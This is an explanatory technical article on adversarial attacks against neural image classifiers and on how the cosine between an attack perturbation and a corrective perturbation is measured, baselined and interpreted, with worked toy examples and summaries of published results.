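# The direction of attack and corrective perturbations in neural classifiers: how it is measured and what it shows about robustness

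## What are attack perturbations and corrective perturbations?

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a label to an input, such as a photograph. An adversarial attack makes a small change to the input, often one that people can't see, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. In a well-known example used by OpenAI, adding a faint, calculated pattern to a picture of a panda causes the classifier to label it a gibbon with high confidence.

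The added pattern is the attack perturbation, written δ, and the altered picture is an adversarial example. Several defences add a small change of their own, a corrective perturbation δ', to restore the right label or to protect it in advance. Both perturbations are lists of numbers, with one number for each value in the image, so each has a direction as well as a size. We can therefore ask whether a correction points in the opposite direction to the attack or off to one side.

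### From a picture to a direction

A grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide becomes a vector of hw numbers, one brightness value per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image needs 3hw numbers (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The largest network they attacked takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each image is a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions.

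The network uses this vector to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. A loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit a given label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of that label. It is close to 0 when that probability is near 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0.

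Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixels. This input gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. As the attacker moves the image along the gradient, the network's top label changes at some point. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top label changes.

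Four pixels are enough to see all of this at work. Take the grey image x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) and a classifier with two classes, in which the panda logit exceeds the gibbon logit by

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.9.

A positive s means panda, a negative s means gibbon, and the decision boundary is the set where s = 0. For this image s = 0.3, so the label is panda. To change the label to gibbon, an attacker can darken the first and third pixels and brighten the other two. Changing each pixel by 0.1 gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the adversarial example x + δ = (0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5), for which s = −0.3.

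A defender who receives those four numbers can raise s by adding δ' = (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, −0.08), a small multiple of the coefficients in the formula. This brings s to 0.1 and changes the label back to panda. The corrected image, x + δ + δ' = (0.78, 0.26, 0.54, 0.42), still differs from the original because δ' does not cancel δ. In a real network, the coefficients also change from place to place because the boundary is curved.

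### How small is small?

The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which is 0.1 for the toy attack. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.2 for the same attack. Some attacks instead minimize the number of altered pixels, the L0 measure. An attacker usually has to stay within a limit ε on one of these measures. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of them perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

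One argument for limiting the size of a perturbation is based on the precision of the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. Its demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used a limit of ε = 0.007, which is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the attacked network's input scale.

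They also explained why such small changes can matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If every pixel shifts by ε in the direction that pushes the score the desired way, the score changes by εmn. The L∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, but its effect on the score grows with n. In the toy image, the effect is 0.1 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.6, which is the fall from 0.3 to −0.3.

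For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common limit is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) applied this limit to nearly all the defences they examined in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Tiny changes to individual pixel values can add up to a much larger change in L2 length. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

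### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what counts as success and how large the change may be. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and weights and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the probabilities that the classifier returns, and decision-based attacks, which use only the label.

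An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one that the attacker chose beforehand. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) includes an early taxonomy in which merely lowering the classifier's confidence is also a possible goal. Targeted attacks are harder but more interesting. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, so they also targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

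A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights but may not know about a correction applied to the input before it reaches the classifier. Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about any test-time correction and has the parameters of every auxiliary network involved. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Results against these two kinds of attacker are not interchangeable.

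### The attacks

The attacks below date from 2014 to 2019, which is old for machine learning, but they are still commonly used in tests. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026), the source of the central measurements of direction, used all of them except PGD, with the default settings of the Foolbox software library.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss). Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, so the perturbation is a dense pattern of equal-sized changes. The toy attack above is an example of FGSM. As Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, taking the sign keeps the direction in which each pixel should move but discards how much each pixel matters.

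**BIM**, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small signed steps and clips each pixel to within ε of its original value after every step. In their experiments, each step changed a pixel by one brightness level out of 255. Because BIM recomputes the gradient at every step, a pixel can change direction and end anywhere within the limit. This makes the perturbation finer than FGSM's.

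**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** works in almost the same way but starts from a random point within the size limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) described the attack as a search for the δ within that limit that maximizes the loss. They restarted it from many random points around the same image and found endpoints that had similar losses but were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. So an image has no single attack perturbation, even for a fixed network and method.

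**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the shortest path across the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, that path is perpendicular to it. For the toy image, this gives δ = (−0.06, 0.03, −0.03, 0.06), which is less than half as long as the FGSM change. For a real network, the attack approximates the boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent to carry the image past the boundary. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation was 0.19 per cent of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7 per cent for FGSM.

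**The Carlini-Wagner attack** also seeks a near-minimal change, but by numerical optimisation. Its L2 form minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f compares the logits and is zero or below exactly when the target class wins, and a search over c balances the two terms. The attacker can also require a margin of confidence, which moves the adversarial example deeper into the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent, and their attacks succeeded against it every time.

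**JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues, changes only a few pixels. It computes how each input value affects each class, ranks the values by how much they favour the target class over the others, changes the highest-ranked values and repeats. On handwritten digits, it reached the target class 97 per cent of the time and changed 4.02 per cent of the input values on average.

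**LocalSearch** is also a greedy pixel attack, but it doesn't use the gradient. It tries changes to single pixels, keeps those that most reduce the probability of the true class, and then searches small squares around them (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*). On ImageNet, the attack changed about 0.5 per cent of the pixels.

**HopSkipJump**, from Chen and colleagues, needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It starts with an image that the classifier gets wrong and approaches the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between that image and the original. At the boundary it tries many small random steps and averages them, with a plus sign for steps that keep the label wrong and a minus sign for the rest. This average estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack moves in that direction, returns to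 the boundary at a point nearer the original, and repeats.

The resulting perturbations differ greatly in length. Morimoto and colleagues give the mean L2 norm over 1,000 successful untargeted attacks of each kind on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Mean L2 norm of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | gradients | 0.157 |
| DeepFool | gradients | 0.196 |
| BIM | gradients | 0.270 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 0.468 |
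| JSMA | gradients | 0.724 |
| FGSM | gradients | 1.139 |
| LocalSearch | probability of the true class | 5.756 |

These figures depend on Foolbox's default settings as well as on the attacks, but settings alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold between the top and bottom rows. LocalSearch makes very large changes to very few pixels.

### Corrections, and the missing original

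The ideal correction is −δ, which would turn x + δ back into x. But the defender has only x + δ and cannot compute δ without the original image x, which would make a correction unnecessary.

The defender also can't tell from the adversarial example alone which image the attacker started with. The toy defender received (0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5). That image could have come from (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) by an FGSM step. It could equally have come from (0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5), also a panda with s = 0.1, if an attacker darkened the first pixel by 0.2. These two possibilities give quite different values of −δ. Only a researcher who runs both the attack and the correction has all three images and can use the reversal cosine to measure how closely the direction of δ' matched that of −δ.

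Some defenders perturb an image before any attack takes place. They may well have the clean image, but there is no δ to reverse yet. Morimoto and colleagues describe a related idea, the "unadversarial" examples of Salman and colleagues, which alter an input to *lower* the loss. Those examples were meant to cope with corrupted images, not directly to resist attacks. Adversarial visual prompting falls between acting before an attack and acting after it, because the defender designs a pattern in advance and then adds it to both clean and attacked inputs.

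Other defenders act on the input as it arrives, and they differ mainly in the information they use. Morimoto and colleagues use the classifier's predicted label. Their re-attack is an ordinary white-box attack on the adversarial example, which lowers the classifier's confidence in the current label until a different label scores highest. The method also requires knowing that the current label is wrong. They leave that judgement to a separate detector and assume that every input they receive is adversarial.

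A purifier uses general knowledge of what images look like to try to remove the attack perturbation before classification. Unless a detector comes first, it has to process clean images as well. Seven of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined are purifiers in the broad sense that they alter the input. Some follow a hand-written objective and others a learned one. Five of the seven use an auxiliary network, which may be a generative model trained to produce realistic images. One of them, by Mao and colleagues, also uses a collection of additional images. The remaining two of the nine change the network's parameters or internal activations instead of the input, so they produce no δ' to compare.

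Cruder methods also produce corrective perturbations. JPEG compression removes fine detail, and blurring averages neighbouring pixels. In both cases, the corrective perturbation is the output minus the input, though nobody chose its direction. Random pixel replacement blackens randomly chosen pixels, without using the label or any regularity of images.

The defender's task was easy in the toy example because there were only two classes, so an image no longer classified as a gibbon had to be classified as a panda. On ImageNet, ruling out "gibbon" leaves 999 classes, and a re-attack can use only the classifier's own scores and gradients to choose among them.

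## How is the angle between two perturbations measured, and what does chance give?

The reversal cosine compares the direction of a correction with the direction that would undo the attack. Morimoto and colleagues compute it as

cos = (−δ · δ') / (‖δ‖ ‖δ'‖).

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖ ‖ is the L2 length. A value of 1 means the correction points exactly opposite to the attack, 0 means it is perpendicular to the attack, and −1 means it pushes the image further in the attack's direction.

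In the four-pixel example, −δ is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and δ' is (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, −0.08). Their dot product is 0.024 and their lengths are 0.2 and 0.126, so the reversal cosine is 0.949, an angle of about 18 degrees. Doubling δ' or multiplying every pixel value by the same factor would not change the cosine, because the formula divides by both lengths. But many classifiers rescale each colour channel by its own factor before the first layer, and a cosine computed after that step can differ from one computed on the pixels.

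Papers differ on the sign of the cosine. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) trained a purifier for face images that outputs a "purification mask", which they subtract from the attacked image. They plot the cosine between this mask and the attack perturbation δ. The added change δ' is minus the mask, so a positive cosine in their plot means that the correction opposes the attack, as it does for Morimoto and colleagues. Comparing δ with δ' directly would give the same number with the opposite sign. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires knowing whether each correction is added or subtracted.

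### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Whether a cosine as small as 0.1 is negligible depends on how many dimensions the image has. The natural first comparison is the cosine between two directions picked independently at random.

Anderson and Berg (2017), in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, derive the mean and variance of the cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions. They rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0, variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

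| Images | Dimensions d | Standard deviation of the cosine | The same as an angle | Range holding 95% of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28, grey) | 784 | 0.036 | 2.0° | ±0.070 |
| CIFAR-10 (32×32, colour) | 3,072 | 0.018 | 1.0° | ±0.035 |
| ImageNet at 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.15° | ±0.0051 |

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a probability density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions the exponent is 0, so every angle is equally likely. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 the exponent is 3,070, and the density at 80 degrees is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ times the density at 90 degrees. The distribution is already very close to normal in five dimensions, so for images the standard deviation describes it almost completely.

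A simple bound applies to vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, as in an FGSM perturbation. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on detecting black-box attacks from their queries, uses the result that two independent vectors of this kind have a cosine beyond ±√(2 ln d / d) with probability at most 2/d. For CIFAR-10, the probability of a cosine beyond ±0.072 is therefore at most about 1 in 1,500. For 224×224 colour images, the threshold drops to ±0.013.

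Low-dimensional examples make chance alignment look more likely than it is for real images. With four pixels, the cosine between random perturbations has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 0.7 per cent of random pairs would have a cosine of at least 0.949, the toy correction's value. On CIFAR-10, the same cosine would be more than 50 standard deviations from zero.

### From a cosine to a length

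Beating chance is a low standard, and it doesn't show how much of the attack a correction could remove. For example, if a correction has a reversal cosine of 0.6, its component directly opposite the attack is 0.6 times its length, and its component perpendicular to the attack is 0.8 times its length, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. So 36 per cent of the correction's squared length lies along the line of the attack.

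The best length for this correction is 0.6, which moves the image back by 0.36 and sideways by 0.48. The image is then still 0.64 away along the line of the attack and 0.48 to the side, so its distance from the original is √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8. Even at the best length, a correction with a cosine of 0.6 leaves 80 per cent of the attack's length in place. A correction of length 1 leaves 89 per cent. At length 1.2 the image is as far from the original as it was before the correction, and anything longer takes it further away.

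When the reversal cosine c is above zero, the best length for the corrective perturbation is c‖δ‖, which brings the attacked input within √(1 − c²)‖δ‖ of the original. At the break-even length, 2c‖δ‖, the corrected input is as far from the original as the attacked input was.

| Reversal cosine | Angle | Share of squared length along the attack | Attack length left at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 1% | 99.5% |
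| 0.3 | 73° | 9% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 53° | 36% | 80% |
| 0.87 | 30° | 75% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 98% | 14% |

A correction can halve the attack's length only if the cosine is at least 0.87. With the ideal length, the toy correction would have left 32 per cent of the attack's length, but it was too short and left 45 per cent.

The last column is a limit, and real corrections can fall far short of it. On CIFAR-10, when Morimoto and colleagues used BIM both to attack and to re-attack, the mean L2 length was 0.270 for the attacks and 0.0008 for the re-attacks. A correction of that length would cancel only 0.3 per cent of an attack of mean length, even if it pointed in exactly the opposite direction. It also couldn't change any pixel value by more than 0.0008, about a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the result as an ordinary image file could erase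 it. Cosine doesn't measure length, so the lengths of both perturbations need to be reported with it.

### What distorts the measure

Some attacks bend their own direction before anyone compares it with a correction. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient g, and the angle this opens up has an exact formula:

cos(g, sign g) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂),

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The toy example is a clean case. The attacker used signs and the defender moved along the raw coefficients (2, −1, 1, −2), whose absolute values sum to 6 and whose L2 length is √10. The formula gives 6/(2 × 3.162) = 0.949, the reversal cosine found above. All of the gap between 0.949 and 1 therefore comes from the attacker's use of signs. The two gradients lie on the same line.

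Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, note that the cosine between a gradient and its sign can lie between 1/√d and 1. It equals 1 when all the entries have the same magnitude. Anderson and Berg show that for Gaussian entries in many dimensions it tends to √(2/π), or about 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. Heavier tails lower the cosine, because a few large entries account for most of the gradient's length, while taking the sign gives every entry equal weight. It is 0.71 for a Laplace distribution, which has moderately heavy tails, and 0.1 if 1 per cent of the entries account for nearly all the length in equal amounts. *signSGD* (2018), which studies the use of gradient signs in training, defines the density of the gradient as the square of this cosine, which is 1 for a fully dense vector and about 0 for a sparse one.

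This loss of direction can make adversarial examples less likely to fool other networks. Cheng and colleagues replaced the signs in an iterative attack with the raw gradient, rescaled to the same length. The share of adversarial examples made for the ImageNet network Inception-v3 that also fooled Inception-v4 rose from 29.4 to 41.9 per cent.

The maximum reversal cosine therefore depends on the pair of methods. If the attacker takes signs, the defender follows the raw gradient, and the entries are roughly Gaussian, even exactly opposite gradients give a cosine of only about 0.8, so a measured 0.4 is half the maximum. If both sides take signs, the maximum is 1 again, but cosines between 0 and 1 shrink. For example, two Gaussian gradients with a cosine of 0.6 produce sign vectors with a cosine of about 0.41.

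The maximum reversal cosine is much lower when a dense correction is compared with a sparse attack. Suppose an attack changes a fraction p of the pixel values by equal amounts, and a dense correction moves every value by the same amount, in the right direction at every attacked pixel. The reversal cosine is still only √p, because most of the correction's length comes from pixels that the attack didn't change. For the 4.02 per cent of values that JSMA changed on handwritten digits, √p is 0.20. For the 0.5 per cent of pixels that LocalSearch changed on ImageNet, it is 0.07. A low cosine with such an attack is therefore partly due to the attack's sparsity, and doesn't show that the correction missed the attacked pixels.

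Clipping has a similar effect. A black pixel can't get darker, so an attack that tries to darken it leaves it unchanged. If 40 per cent of the pixel values in an FGSM attack stay unchanged for this reason, and the correction reverses the intended sign everywhere, the cosine is √0.6, or 0.77. This matters most for images with large black or white areas, such as handwritten digits. Cheng and colleagues note that clipping to the size limit ε mostly affects the last few steps of an iterative attack, when many pixels are already near the limit. This clipping distorts a rescaled gradient only partly, because the pixels still inside the limit keep their proportions.

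Averaging hides differences between images. A mean cosine of 0.4 could come from 1,000 images that each have a cosine of 0.4, so that the best correction leaves 92 per cent of every attack's length. It could also come from 400 images with perfect reversal and 600 with none. A mean of 0 could come from equal numbers of images at 0.5 and −0.5. Morimoto and colleagues give means over 1,000 examples without a spread, so we can't tell such cases apart from their figures. A histogram would distinguish them, and the mean of the *squared* cosine would partly do so. It measures the average share of the correction's squared length that lies along the attack, which is 16 per cent if every image has a cosine of 0.4 and 40 per cent for the mix of 400 and 600.

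### A fairer baseline than random noise

The 1/√d figure assumes that at least one of the two perturbations is equally likely to point in any direction. Perturbations that change a classifier's label are not. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a small successful attack on most images. They also tried 2,000 random perturbations per image, each up to five times as long as the attack. For the median pair of classes, only 2.57 per cent of the attackable test images changed label under any of the 2,000. For VGG-19, the ImageNet architecture that Morimoto and colleagues also used, random perturbations changed the label of 1.4 per cent of images, even at up to ten times the length of the attack.

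An attack and a re-attack both come from the gradients of one network, and both move the image along directions to which that network is unusually sensitive. If there are few such directions, perturbations for two unrelated images will overlap more than random noise would. A cosine above 1/√d might then show only that both perturbations came from the same network, not that one reverses the other.

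How much the baseline widens is a matter of variance. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, worked out the spread of the cosine for independent vectors that vary more in some directions than in others. With mean zero and many dimensions, the variance of the cosine is approximately

Σσᵢ⁴ / (Σσᵢ²)²,

where σᵢ² is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It is smallest, at 1/d, when all the σᵢ² are equal. So isotropic noise gives the narrowest baseline of all for two vectors drawn from the same centred distribution.

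Suppose that 90 per cent of the variance of CIFAR-10 perturbations lay in 30 equally strong directions and the rest were spread evenly over the other 3,042. The cosine between two unrelated perturbations would then have a standard deviation of 0.16, nine times the isotropic value, and a cosine of 0.1 would be common. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) suggests treating the inverse of the cosine's variance as an effective dimension, which in this example would be 37 instead of 3,072.

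Smooth image structure has the same effect. Anderson and Berg observe that natural images have a power spectrum of about 1/f², so gradual changes in brightness across the picture account for most of the variation. The cosine between two unrelated 32×32 grey patterns with this spectrum and no overall brightness shift has a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.031 for pixel-by-pixel noise. Raw gradients may be much rougher than these patterns, but the concern does apply to blurring and to purifiers, which tend to smooth perturbations and rarely reverse them, according to sensitivity maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026).

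The centre of the baseline can shift as well. If all perturbations share a common pattern, the expected cosine is, by Smith and colleagues' formula, the squared length of that pattern divided by the total expected squared length. A pattern that makes up a tenth of the squared length gives unrelated pairs an average cosine of 0.1. The baseline can also be narrower than 1/√d if the attack and the correction come from different distributions, for instance if the attack is fine grain and the correction is broad, smooth patches. The direction of the error is therefore unknown until it is measured.

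Then there is dependence built into the geometry. *Mind the Gap* gives a neat example from the series of random points that HopSkipJump tries. The step from the first point to the second and the step from the second to the third share the second point, and this alone gives them a cosine of −0.5, although the points themselves are independent. The attack and the correction share a point too, namely the adversarial example. Imagine a purifier that returns the original image plus fresh random noise as long as the attack. Its reversal cosine is about 0.71, which sounds like substantial reversal, yet its output is exactly as far from the original as the attacked image was. (The correction's length is 1.41 times that of the attack, which is the break-even length 2c‖δ‖.)

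A better control uses the same perturbations but pairs each one with a perturbation from a different image. With 1,000 images, a researcher can compare the reversed attack on each image with the corrections for the other 999, which gives 999,000 mismatched pairs. The network, the attack method and the image structure still contribute to the cosine in these pairs, so any excess in the matched pairs is specific to the image. A stricter control would mismatch only images with the same original class and the same wrong class, because attacks that turn cats into dogs may share a direction, and so may the corrections that turn the dogs back into cats.

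Shuffling can also test significance. The researcher re-pairs all the images at random many times and counts how often the mean cosine is as high as it is under the real pairing. *Gamma Mixture Modeling for Cosine Similarity in Small Language Models* (2025) describes such permutation tests as a common way to obtain a p-value for cosine similarity, but notes that they need a large dataset to estimate the far tail accurately.

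Another control replaces each correction with an artificial one that has the same spectrum, meaning the same strength at every spatial frequency, but random phases. The artificial correction is equally smooth, but its features are in different places. Scrambling the pixel positions instead keeps the sizes of the changes, and therefore the sparsity, but destroys the smoothness. If a correction has a higher cosine than both controls, texture and sparsity don't fully explain it, though only the shuffled pairs can show that the correction fits the particular image.

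### A detectable cosine can still be negligible

The distinction between a real effect and a large one matters most when the cosine is near zero. On ImageNet, Morimoto and colleagues found a mean reversal cosine of 0.005 for HopSkipJump attacks that they re-attacked with FGSM. For a single image, this would be weak evidence of an effect, since it is only about two standard deviations (0.0026 each) above zero under isotropic chance. But the mean of 1,000 independent cosines would have a standard error of 0.0026/√1,000, or about 0.00008, which puts 0.005 some 60 standard errors above zero.

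That calculation assumes the isotropic spread. If the cosines varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.003 and the same mean would be compatible with zero. If the mismatched pairs also averaged 0.005, the result would be real but unrelated to reversing a particular attack.

None of this affects its practical size. At a cosine of 0.005, 0.0025 per cent of the correction's squared length lies along the attack. Even at the best possible length, such a correction would bring the image closer to the original by only about 1/80,000 of the attack's length.

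## Why might a correction point back along the attack?

The expectation of a reversal comes from the simplest kind of classifier. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes the score s(x) = w · x + b and the sign of s decides the label. The decision boundary is then flat, and w is its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the smallest L2 attack in closed form:

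δ = −s(x) w / ‖w‖².

The attack runs along the normal because any sideways movement would add length without changing the score.

The defender has x + δ and follows the gradient that lowers confidence in the wrong label. If a panda has become a gibbon, the probability of gibbon is 1/(1 + eˢ), the cross-entropy loss for that label is log(1 + eˢ), and the gradient of the loss is

∇L = p(panda) · w.

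This is a positive multiple of w, whereas δ is a negative multiple, so the reversal cosine is exactly 1.

In the four-pixel example, w is (2, −1, 1, −2) and the DeepFool attack, with its 2 per cent overshoot, is −0.0306w. The attack leaves the score at −0.006, so a correction of just over 0.0006w restores the panda label. This correction points exactly opposite to the attack but removes only about 2 per cent of its length.

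Neither direction depends on x, so a correction computed for one panda would point exactly opposite to the smallest attack on any other panda. Mismatched pairs of pandas would therefore have a cosine of 1 as well.

### The argument for neural networks

Morimoto and colleagues argue that a network behaves in nearly this way close to an adversarial example. They first assume that the attack δ is near-minimal, so x + δ lies just past the boundary. Moving back by a small fraction μ of the attack then restores the original label, so the change −μδ is a very short successful correction. They take it as the approximate solution to the re-attack's problem of finding the smallest change that alters the label.

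The success of −μδ proves that a small change can restore the correct class, but some other change might be smaller, and the gradient might point in a different direction. Deriving the direction therefore requires further premises. The logits of all classes other than the true one and the wrong one must be low enough to ignore, which leaves a two-class problem. The model must also be linear, with a binary cross-entropy loss and no regularisation term. The gradient at x + δ is then a multiple of −δ, as in the derivation above.

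The correction only has to lead into the region of the right class, so they don't claim that restoring the label requires this much precision. They also note that a large μ, strong logits for other classes, and complicated boundaries make the estimate inaccurate. A model with one extra class shows how these problems are connected.

### What a third class does

Take a linear classifier with a true class c, a wrong class a and a third class b, whose weight vectors w_c, w_a and w_b have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The smallest attack from c to a runs along w_a − w_c, so the ideal reversal is (w_c − w_a)/√2. The re-attack instead follows the gradient of the loss for class a:

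g = Σ pₖwₖ − w_a = p_c(w_c − w_a) + p_b(w_b − w_a),

where the p's are the probabilities at the adversarial example. Ozbulak and colleagues derive the same form for neural networks, with differences between logit gradients in place of differences between weight vectors. The re-attack heads towards every alternative class at once, in proportion to its probability.

Dividing the dot product of g with the ideal reversal by the length of g gives the reversal cosine:

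cos = (p_c + 1 − p_a) / (√2 · √(p_c² + (1 − p_a)² + p_b²)).

| Probabilities (c, a, b) | Re-attack direction g | Arithmetic | Cosine | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5w_c − 0.5w_a | 1 / (1.414 × 0.707) | 1 | c |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4w_c − 0.6w_a + 0.2w_b | 1 / (1.414 × 0.748) | 0.945 | c |
| 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.05w_c − 0.40w_a + 0.35w_b | 0.45 / (1.414 × 0.534) | 0.60 | b |

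The new label in the last row follows from the logits. Class a leads class b by ln(0.60/0.35) = 0.54, and a step of size t along g closes that gap by 0.75t, so b overtakes a at t = 0.72. Class a leads the true class, c, by ln 12 = 2.48, and the same step closes that gap by only 0.45t, so c would not overtake a until t = 5.5, when b would already be far ahead of both.

In this model, each alternative's logit rises at a rate equal to its starting probability. The most likely alternative starts with the highest logit among them and gains fastest, so a straight re-attack restores the right label exactly when the true class is the runner-up. The cosine is (2 + r)/(2√(1 + r + r²)), where r = p_b/p_c. It depends only on this ratio, so the confidence in the wrong class has no separate effect. The cosine is 0.866 when b and c are tied and falls towards 0.5 as p_b grows relative to p_c.

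A minimal attack can't produce the last row. It stops where the image first leaves the region of c, and at that point a and c are tied with no class above them, so the cosine is at least 0.866. With many classes tied for first place, the minimum would fall towards 0.71. To reach probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, the attacker must have aimed for a and continued through the region of b. If the attack is retraced, the image first passes from a into b, and it reaches c only when it has moved about 3.6 times as far as it did to reach b. Even a correction with a reversal cosine of 1 would therefore return the label b if it stopped at the first change of label.

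Morimoto and colleagues describe this failure for attacks aimed at low-ranked classes, which succeed less often. They also describe a second failure, in which the two regions touch but the gradient points away from the right one. Their illustrations are two-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data, made with t-SNE. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, warn that such projections distort distances and can put separate points in the same place. So the pictures are weak evidence of which region lies between two others.

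Overshoot has a similar effect without changing the attack's direction. Suppose the attacker starts from probabilities of 0.4 for c, 0.4 for a and 0.2 for b, and continues along the same line until the logit of a has risen by 1 and that of c has fallen by 1. The probabilities become 0.10 for c, 0.76 for a and 0.14 for b. The cosine drops from 0.945 to 0.82, and the re-attack now ends in b, which has replaced c as the nearest alternative to a. In the terms of Morimoto and colleagues, this overshoot is a large μ.

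A DeepFool re-attack moves straight towards the nearest boundary, which avoids the mixture of directions. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it would move towards c, and the cosine would be 1. With 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, it would move towards b, which is at a distance of 0.38 compared with 1.76 for c, and the cosine would be 0.5.

Adding more classes can't bring the cosine below 0.5 in this model, because every direction w_k − w_a in the mixture has a cosine of at least 0.5 with the ideal reversal. Many cosines measured on trained networks are below 0.5, so competition between classes can't be the only cause.

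### Curvature, inexact attacks and other norms

The shortest L2 attack meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, and the gradient of the score at that point is also perpendicular to the boundary. So with two classes the reversal cosine is 1, however much the boundary curves. Curvature affects the cosine when the attack lands beside the nearest boundary point or goes past it.

Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 from the image and the attack lands 0.2 to the side of the nearest point. If the boundary is flat, the angle between the attack and the normal is 11 degrees, and its cosine is 0.98. If the wrong class bulges towards the image with a radius of 0.5, the normal at the landing point is turned 24 degrees away from the attack, which increases the angle to 34 degrees and lowers the cosine to 0.82. A boundary that curves around the image reduces the angle, because its normal turns in the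 same direction as the attack.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports the cosine between an attack and the gradient at the attacked image, which shows how closely the attack follows the normal, for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. For DeepFool, which is designed to take the shortest route, the cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.21 on WRN-28-10 and 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees) on ResNet-18, which are much deeper. A re-attack that follows the raw gradient starts in the direction of that gradient, so if other classes are negligible, these are also its initial reversal cosines.

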